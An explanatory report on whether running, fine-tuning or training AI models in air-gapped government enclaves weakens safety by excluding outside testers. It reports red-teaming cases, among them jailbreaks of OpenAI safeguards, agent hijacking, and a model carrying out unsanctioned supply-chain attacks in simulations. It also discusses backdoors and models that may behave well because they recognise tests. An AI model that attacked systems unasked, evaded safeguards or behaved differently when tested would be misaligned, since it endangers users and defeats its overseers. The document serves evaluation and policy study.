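# Does building AI models in isolated national enclaves make them less safe?

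## What is an isolated national enclave, and what is built inside one?

An isolated national enclave is a computing site where a government runs or builds AI models that outsiders cannot access. The machines are not connected to the internet, the staff hold security clearances, and removing the contents is a crime. Weapons laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies keep such sites because the data they work with may not leave. The best-documented one is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where nuclear weapons scientists have had a copy of an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer since 2025.

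Isolation matters for safety because much of what we know about how AI models fail comes from people outside the organisations that made them. Academics probe models, specialist testers get early access, and users post about their bad experiences. An enclave deliberately shuts out most of these people. It also shuts out thieves and spies, and can give a state a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of outside scrutiny depends on what the people inside are doing, and "building AI in an enclave" covers fairly different activities.

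### Weights, air gaps and clearances

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus software that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. A computer has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions better. It repeats this across billions or trillions of words. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, but can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Someone who can only send questions to a company's server has far less control over the model.

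An enclave has no network link to the outside, a separation called an air gap, so a model's weights have to be brought across it. The simplest method is to carry them in. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the company's o3 model. A site with frequent transfers can install a data diode, which has a light source on the outside and a light sensor on the inside, so files can enter but nothing can leave through it.

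Files entering and leaving an enclave go through different checks, which affects safety work. Staff can bring in a new testing tool through a diode once they have scanned it for malicious code. But before they can send out a log of alarming model behavior, an official must read it and approve its release.

A clearance is the state's permission for one person to see secrets up to a given level, granted after investigators have looked into that person's history, finances and foreign ties. It rarely gives access to everything at that level, because staff must also show that their job requires the particular information. The United States has three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Analysts handle the most sensitive intelligence in sealed rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs. The government does not have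 to build the computers in these rooms itself. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI laboratories, announced in July 2026 that it would put its commercial platform inside SCIFs. The contractor Leidos is to handle the accreditation and the secure architecture.

The Pentagon has a separate scale for cloud computing, which it uses in its announcements about AI. Impact Level 5 is the top grade for sensitive but unclassified information. Impact Level 6, or IL6, is for data classified up to secret. Reports differ on what IL7 covers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as the strictest grade, for top secret and other highly sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) also places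 it above IL6, but according to DW, both levels stop at secret. DefenseScoop's description is more plausible, since a stricter grade for the same class of information would have little point.

Users meet friction even on unclassified systems such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which runs at IL5 and so is not an enclave. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that twenty minutes of work with a commercial model at home took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no programming interface and no way to build agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). This is one anonymous person's experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release that reports hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform. But it fits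 a pattern familiar from locked-down office computers, where the model arrives first and the tools around it come later, if at all.

### Running, fine-tuning and training from scratch

What a state does with weights inside an enclave decides how much of the outside world's safety work still applies to them.

If an agency only runs a finished company model, the weights in the enclave are the same as, or nearly the same as, weights that outsiders have already tested, so the outsiders' findings apply to a fair degree. They don't apply fully, because weapons designers ask questions that the public doesn't, and the enclave may not have the filters and monitoring that the company uses in its commercial service.

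When an agency fine-tunes a model inside the enclave, outsiders' tests become a less reliable guide to it because they cover only the version before fine-tuning. Only people with access to the enclave can find out what the extra training changed. If the agency trains a model from scratch, outsiders have no earlier version to test, and people inside must do all the safety work.

Los Alamos is an example of an enclave that runs a finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promised "o1 or another o-series model" for Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the two other US weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips and had moved to a classified network earlier that year. (Keating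 dates the move to August.) The laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the uses. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so the weapons scientists received a model only weeks old, and anyone outside could buy access to it and probe it. Assuming the copy delivered in briefcases matched the public one, this is about as favourable a case for outside testing as an enclave can offer. It becomes less favourable as the copy ages, unless someone delivers a newer one.

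The Pentagon's classified networks are a larger and less clear case. Anthropic's Claude models were the first there, through the data-analysis company Palantir, until a dispute over contract terms led the department to look elsewhere. In March 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Bloomberg that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments"; *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026) gives his full statement. Starting to move off Anthropic's products would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their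 AI on IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to operate there. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved, the under secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters, and military users of Maven, an intelligence and targeting system that Palantir supplies, were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

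"Government-owned environments" could mean two things. The government might hold the weights, as Los Alamos does, or the company might keep the weights and run its service on the government's isolated servers. In the second arrangement, the company can in principle still update its safeguards if it has cleared staff to do so, which it cannot do once it has handed over the weights. OpenAI's Pentagon contract looks like the second arrangement. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, as saying that the contract limits use to a cloud interface, because a model that runs only in a data centre cannot go directly into a weapon or a sensor.

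The May agreements also include suppliers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and alter. Michael described the plan as a mix of open and proprietary models. The Pentagon can technically fine-tune the open ones without asking a supplier, so it may already be modifying models on its networks as well as running finished ones. Vincent also describes the frontier models on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform as government-tuned. If the classified versions are too, outsiders' tests of the commercial products are weaker evidence of how those versions behave.

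The clearest example of fine-tuning inside an enclave is a product Palantir began offering US agencies in June 2026, which lets them adapt NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on air-gapped machines. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), an agency can train the model on its own data, keep refining it with feedback from live operations, and retain the resulting weights. NVIDIA argues that open models are safer to adopt because independent researchers can inspect them for vulnerabilities, bias and unintended behaviour. That is true of Nemotron as NVIDIA publishes it, but not of a version an agency has refined on secret data, because no independent researcher will have a copy.

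Smaller firms sell the same service. Sherman Williams, who invests in military start-ups, told Defense One that they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They make open models usable in classified settings, through what Williams called secure fine-tuning. Williams concedes that these models trail the leaders, but argues that a model 85% as capable that works on a broken military network is worth more than a better one in an unreachable data centre. If buyers agree, many of the models running in enclaves will be altered versions of near-frontier models, some months behind the best.

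**Training inside.** The most detailed account of a state training a model on secret data comes from Israel. In March 2025, the Guardian article *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead had spoken about it at a conference in Tel Aviv. The article came from a joint investigation, and +972 Magazine published a longer version, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

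Before building its own model, the unit asked OpenAI for direct access to its model and permission to integrate it into an internal, offline system, and OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which have few transcripts online, though the army had plenty. According to one source, the training data came to 100 billion words, some of them from surveillance, and everyday calls with no intelligence value were useful because they supplied ordinary speech. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is not publicly known whether the army has since used it.

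It is also not public whether Unit 8200 started from an existing open model, and the size of its data is only a weak hint. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that South Korea's A.X K1, a large national model that a consortium trained from scratch, used about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A hundred billion Arabic words would be roughly one or two per cent of that, which suits training a small model from scratch or further training a large one that someone else made. Unit 8200 could have done either, and no outsider has tested the result.

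In the United States, training models inside an enclave is so far mostly a plan. In December 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, asked companies and universities for ideas on "Capabilities for Classified AI Development and Deployment", including preparing training data and developing models. The announcement (NNSA, 2025) refers to "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". It was only a request for information, which comes well before a contract or a trained model. The data, however, already exist. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the government's wider AI-for-science programme plans to have AI search the results of past weapons tests and classified experiments, as well as unclassified nuclear research that sometimes exists only in handwritten notes,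 paper files or photographs on film. The Pentagon has also planned for companies to train models on classified data.

| Case | Activity inside | What stage it has reached | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, o3 on Venado | Running | In use since 2025 | The public o3 |
| Pentagon IL6 and IL7 networks | Running; fine-tuning possible with open models | ChatGPT and Grok in use on Maven by September 2026 | The commercial versions |
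| Palantir and NVIDIA offering | Fine-tuning | On sale since June 2026 | The open Nemotron models, before an agency alters them |
| Israel's Unit 8200 | Training, starting point unknown | In training in late 2024 | Nothing |
| US nuclear security agency | Development, not yet defined | Request for ideas, closed January 2026 | Nothing yet |

These are only the enclaves that have been announced or that journalists have uncovered. There are surely others; +972 Magazine mentions that British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models.

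### Most sovereign models are neither sealed nor secret

Governments often describe their national AI projects as "sovereign". A sovereign model is one that a state builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It need not be isolated, though the word can suggest that. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, not as literal self-sufficiency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed.

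The best count of government-backed AI projects comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The first edition of its Sovereign AI Index, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) summarises the August update, which lists 184 in 67 countries. Most are data centres and supercomputers. About 63 involve models. Of those, 21 train a model from scratch, and most of the others whose origins are known adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one.

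Very few of these projects are clearly closed. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports a review by one of the index's authors of the 50 language-model projects in the first edition, which found that 43 had released their weights in some form or had announced that they would. Only three were clearly closed: a Brazilian model at its launch, a Vietnamese administrative pilot and Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use. Even a closed model need not be air-gapped. The hardware usually depends on foreign companies. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud, for example, keeps government data inside the emirate but runs on NVIDIA chips in a data centre region of the American company Oracle.

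CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China and counts only projects with a documented government commitment. That excludes projects at Los Alamos and the Pentagon, as well as any programme like Unit 8200's while it remains secret. The index therefore supports the claim that nearly all announced projects outside the two leading countries are open to inspection, but it can't show how common secret projects are.

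Switzerland's Apertus shows that a country can build its own model without isolating it. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch with public money, and in September 2025 they published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Anyone can test it, attack it or study how it works. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Confidentiality is involved only in Ticino's adaptation. If researchers abroad report a flaw in Apertus, Ticino can check whether its own version has inherited it. An agency that trained its model alone on secret data would have no such outside findings to learn from.

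### Which legal duties apply inside

Several recent laws require AI developers to submit to outside scrutiny or report serious incidents. Almost none of these requirements apply to a government that runs a model in an enclave.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that are put on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor that runs a model for a defence ministry is therefore exempt along with the ministry. The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its isolation, so the Act covers an air-gapped system at a tax office but not an army chatbot on the open internet. The purpose must be exclusive, so under recital 24 the Act covers a system with both military and civilian purposes, as well as a military system that somebody later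 uses for police work.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, don't apply to an intelligence agency that trains a model for its own analysts. The exemption mentions AI systems, and the Act treats general-purpose models in a separate chapter, but the duties in that chapter fall on providers who place a model on the European market, which such an agency does not do. The EU's code of practice for these models builds on the same chapter. Companies that sign its safety and security part commit, for their most capable models, to bring in independent external evaluators (with some exceptions) and to report serious incidents to the authorities. A signatory has these obligations for the model it sells, but no one has them for a version that a defence ministry has fine-tuned for purely military use.

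California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third-party assessors, though they need not hire any, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Even without that exclusion, constitutional law would protect a federal enclave from direct state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court held that states may not directly regulate a federal facility unless Congress clearly allows it, even if a private contractor operates the site, as one does at Los Alamos. Under the same rule, Illinois's SB 315 can impose its external evaluation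 and incident duties on the companies that supply models, but not on a federal agency that runs them.

Supplier companies thus keep their legal duties for their own products. Those duties also do some good inside the enclave, because a flaw fixed before delivery never gets in. After delivery, the company may not learn what its model does there. If its cleared staff learn of an incident, the details may be secrets they can't lawfully share with a state office in Sacramento. Once delivered, the model is governed by the terms of the contract, such as OpenAI's restriction to a cloud interface, and by any rules the agency sets for itself.

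Those rules could be strict, and a capable team could follow them well. Much safety work needs nothing from outside. Cleared staff can run a published set of test questions on an isolated machine as easily as on any other. But Unit 8200, which had plenty of data and worked in secret, made little progress until the war of October 2023 brought it reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to one security source, only a very exclusive group of companies had the knowledge they brought. The unit needed outsiders just to build the model. Testing a model, learning from its failures and understanding why it fails may or may not depend on outsiders more than building it does. The question for each kind of safety work is whether it needs people, data or tools from outside.

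## What do outside testers find, and which of them could enter an enclave?

Testing has a better public record of what outsiders contribute than any other kind of AI safety work. Much of that record comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test companies' models under voluntary agreements. Two private organisations do similar work: METR, which measures how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. The cases below all come from ordinary AI companies. No comparable account of a model in an enclave is public, so these cases can only suggest what an enclave's staff would have to find without help.

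### Faults that outsiders have found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses a computer on a person's behalf. It had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have used them to control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but when it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

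The CAISI team included people who knew conventional cybersecurity and people who knew AI agents, and it seems to have needed both. Conventional security specialists alone might well have stopped when the flaws looked harmless.

UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. OpenAI also switched off parts of the system, including account bans, so the testers could probe one layer at a time. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on almost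 any forbidden request. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs and outputs).

By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the jailbreak was ready. This makes the public service safer, but it would help little on an air-gapped network unless the agency ran an equivalent system, because OpenAI couldn't see the warnings or ban anyone there.

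Both sides of such a collaboration like to report success, and neither has much reason to publicise a test that found nothing. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the deep access AISI received from OpenAI and Anthropic, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes previously undiscovered vulnerabilities at both companies, but relies on what the companies said. The published cases therefore show that outsiders can find serious faults, but not how often they do.

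Outside testing went less well for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Before release, OpenAI had red-teamed the model for cybersecurity and biology and, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Those partners were using the model for their own work rather than trying to break it. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's testers then needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

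Outsiders also test what models do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. In the summer of 2026, AISI's routine tests found agents trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real could be harmed. To see what the model would attempt by itself, the testers turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

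OpenAI may have noticed this tendency in its own tests, so the case is weaker evidence that developers miss problems. But the institute knew to look for it because it and several companies had disclosed real incidents of the same kind. A team unaware of those incidents would have had little reason to write the test.

A model in an enclave would probably have such faults too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the best safeguards are getting stronger. For some kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. Jailbreaks matter less inside an enclave, because they are mainly a danger when strangers can use the model and an enclave's users have clearances, though a disloyal employee could still use one. An agent that exceeds its instructions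 is a problem anywhere. Hijacking may matter more inside, because text in the documents an agent reads can hijack it, and intelligence agencies have their models read material that adversaries wrote. An air gap would stop an attacker from taking remote control of the computer, but not from misleading the analyst who relies on the output.

### What each level of access allows

How much testers can find depends on how much access they have to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

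| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with filters switched off | That a fault exists, if a request happens to expose it |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | How likely a bad answer is, and a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do |
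| White-box | Also see and change all the model's internal states, and train it towards any goal | Whether it has dangerous abilities or hidden behaviours that questioning missed |

A clean result from black-box testing proves little. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with grey-box access can look up the probability the model gives to each word of that answer and multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer, without waiting for the model to produce it.

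Fine-tuning can help testers find out whether a model can explain something it normally refuses to, because a little extra training can remove the refusal. This is useful to know about any model whose weights might be stolen or whose owner intends to train it further.

White-box access helps most with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a certain phrase or pattern, the trigger, appears. A tester who can only question the model would have to guess the trigger, and Charnock and colleagues say questioning has proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope.

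Testers also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: what went into the training data, how the company deploys the model, what its own tests found, and how its safeguards work. They also cite the EU's code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI's biology work with OpenAI looks generous by these standards, because although the access was mostly black-box, it came with a lot of information and time. White-box access is rarer. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed company model.

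Anyone who holds a model's weights has white-box access to it, so testers inside an enclave might have better access than most outside testers. If OpenAI's terms allow it, cleared staff at Los Alamos could examine o3's internals in ways that outside evaluators of closed models could not. The harder problem is how many testers get in and how much they differ from one another.

### Why numbers and variety matter

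Suppose a model has a fault and each tester, working independently, has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that ten testers all miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 40%. With 100 testers, that chance rises to a little over 99%.

This only works if the testers are independent. People who took the same courses and use the same software tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones. Suppose all the testers share one method that can expose only one fault in ten, and each tester has a 50% chance of noticing a fault that the method can expose. A single tester then has a 5% chance, on average, of finding a given fault (a tenth of 50%). Ten testers together have only about a 10% chance, and so do 100, because adding testers doesn't help with faults the method can't expose.

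If the same 100 people are split into ten groups whose methods are unrelated, and each method can expose one fault in ten, the chance that all ten groups miss a given fault is about 0.9^10, or 35%. The chance that at least one group finds it rises to 65%.

| Testers | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
|---|---|
| 10, fully independent | 40% |
| 100, fully independent | 99% |
| 100, all using one method | 10% |
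| 100, in ten groups with ten different methods | 65% |

In this example, ten testers with independent methods do four times better than 100 who share a method. The numbers are invented, and real testers fall somewhere between identical and independent. Still, the CAISI case shows the effect on a small scale, because the flaws became dangerous only when someone combined methods from two fields.

A small team can partly make up for its size. Ten independent testers have a 99% chance that at least one of them finds a given fault if each has a 40% chance instead of 5%, and white-box access with months to work might raise each tester's chance that much for some faults. Automation also helps. Raconteur reports that AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or perform illicit tasks, and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one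 for every 29 attempts. An enclave with enough hardware could also generate millions of attempts, but it couldn't so easily generate an approach that none of its staff had thought of.

### Who drops out at the door

An outside tester has to get past several filters to work in an enclave, and each removes a different group.

The first barrier is nationality, which excludes whole organisations. The United States gives security clearances only to its own citizens, with narrow exceptions. UK AISI, whose testers did much of the work described above, could not enter an American enclave on the usual terms. Nor could many foreign citizens at American universities and AI companies. Safety research is an international field. The paper on access levels is a fair sample, with four of its five authors listing institutions in Britain or Belgium, though where people work is only a rough guide to their citizenship.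 A small country loses even more testers, since most of the world's testers are foreigners to it. Israel's Unit 8200 got its expertise from reservists who worked for American companies, but this is possible only for countries whose citizens hold such jobs and owe military service.

Requiring a clearance excludes people who fail the vetting and people who don't want the state looking into their lives. It also excludes people who don't already have one when a model comes out, because vetting for the most sensitive work takes months and new models arrive faster than that. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 between April and September 2026. If vetting takes six months, a tester who applied when the first came out would have started work after the last was already in use. In practice, the testers are therefore people who already hold a clearance, mostly through government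 or its contractors. In the United States, an agency or contractor must sponsor each applicant, so the organisation that runs the model can have a large say in who tests it.

The next obstacle is that testers would have to be there in person. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation of company models "preferred but currently unfeasible", and they are writing about commercial offices, not weapons laboratories. UK AISI's biology testing took about three months of repeated attacks and fixes. In an enclave, testers would have to spend much of that time on site, without a phone or laptop. A large institute could perhaps spare someone, but a professor with classes to teach or a non-profit with a handful of staff and several companies to test probably couldn't.

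Testers in an enclave also leave most of their equipment behind. AISI has published much of its testing software, so an agency can download it, scan it and carry it in. But the GPT-6 Astra test needed other language models to simulate the scenario, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An enclave would have to bring in those models too, or do without them.

The need-to-know rule excludes fewer people but limits what the remaining testers can learn. A cleared tester may receive permission to question a model without learning what data it was trained on or what the analysts use it for, which are two of the four kinds of information that Charnock and colleagues list. A tester who doesn't know what the analysts ask the model can't test it on their questions. Companies restrict information too, and the same paper recommends giving evaluators only what their role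 requires. But a company can choose to relax its restrictions, as OpenAI did when it showed UK AISI its internal policies to get better results. An official who shares secrets too freely may be breaking the law.

Limits on publication exclude people who meet every other requirement for entry but need to discuss their work publicly. A doctoral student needs papers, and a non-profit needs to show its donors and the public what it found. The limits also keep findings from other developers. After AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra, any other developer could run a similar test on its own model. A tester who found the same behaviour in an enclave could tell only the people there, who might fix that one model. Outside evaluators also sign non-disclosure agreements with companies, but a company can let them publish once it has fixed a fault, and often does.

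The remaining testers are the agency's own staff, cleared contractors, the supplier's cleared employees and perhaps CAISI. If five of the original 100 people in the example remain, their chance of finding the fault falls from 99% to about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), even if they are independent. They may not be, because they came through the same agencies and training.

### Foreign testers can lose access without an enclave

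Some of this loss would happen even without enclaves. In 2026, governments and companies kept foreign testers away from several commercial models that were neither classified nor air-gapped.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the longest wait. Anthropic had invited it to join Project Glasswing, through which about 200 organisations received Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and ENISA learned that it would not get access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* notes that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept their access. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, a sister model, in July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by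 then added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not have access to Mythos 5.1, which was already out.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times found that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In April, the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found it to be the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, in three out of ten attempts. Anthropic did not explain its decision to reporters. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic said in its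 launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

Later that month, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described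 tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't arrange, so the institute evidently still has special access to OpenAI's models.

After the Mythos 5.1 decision, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more like it, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that a body dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. The British government played the matter down, telling ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The October reversal counts against McBride's prediction so far. Newton-Rex's complaint still holds, because the institute's access depends on goodwill in Washington and San Francisco, and a British law could not easily compel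 an American company to hand over a model before launch.

These episodes show that a government can keep foreign testers away from a model without building an enclave, so isolation is not to blame for all the lost scrutiny. But the American request collapsed within weeks, perhaps partly because it was only a request, whereas the nationality rule for clearances is a standing rule that no company can waive. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, an American enclave that admits only Americans excludes the government tester with more capacity.

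### How good is the testing that an enclave gives up?

A defender of enclaves can reply that outside testing of company models is often poor, so losing it matters less than it might seem. Much of the evidence supports this. External evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time the EU's code suggests. Charnock and colleagues add that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. They say that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

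When Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model's rate of deception was low, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. The paper suggests that full transcripts of the developer's own evaluations might help to show whether this was the reason. METR had a similar difficulty in an evaluation for OpenAI. OpenAI assured it that nothing in the company's internal results contradicted its findings, which is useful, but METR did not see the results themselves. A company can also decide not to use a particular tester at all, as the Mythos 5.1 episode showed.

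So an enclave's staff would only have to match a week of mostly black-box testing by outsiders who may not see the company's results. A few competent people with the weights and several months might well do that.

The reply is much weaker for the period after release, when the company loses most of its control. Anyone can buy access and try to break the model for as long as it stays on sale. CAISI found its two flaws in a product already on the market. Short tests can also be useful, since six hours were enough for GPT-5.5. The hundred testers in the example represent this later period better than the week before launch.

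An agency that runs an unmodified public model gets only part of the benefit of this work, and gets it later. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in one business day because it ran on OpenAI's servers, but a copy behind an air gap has to wait for the next delivery. Some repairs would never reach the agency. After UK AISI's biology tests, OpenAI improved its monitoring, enforcement and classifiers, and an agency that received only the weights would have none of these. The agency benefits even less if it fine-tunes the model. A model trained inside the enclave on secret data doesn't benefit at all, because it doesn't get even a short, shallow outside test.

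## Can cleared government testers replace outside ones?

Governments already employ testers with clearances, who are better placed than any outsider to check for a few dangers. Whether they can replace everyone an enclave shuts out depends on whether they know enough about AI and are free to report bad news to someone who can act on it.

### What only cleared testers can judge

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious case for cleared testers. If a chatbot answers a detailed question about building a bomb, an outsider can't tell whether the answer is correct, because the correct answer is secret. A cleared weapons scientist can check it, and also knows which steps are hard and therefore which questions are worth asking.

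Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons laboratories' parent agency, to test whether its models will share sensitive nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. The article is one of the few public accounts of testing inside an enclave, but it does not report the findings.

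After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear questions in people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic describes the main difficulty as secrecy on both sides, since the NNSA couldn't reveal weapons secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then generated test prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, the NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and they repeated the cycle to improve it. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300 test prompts.

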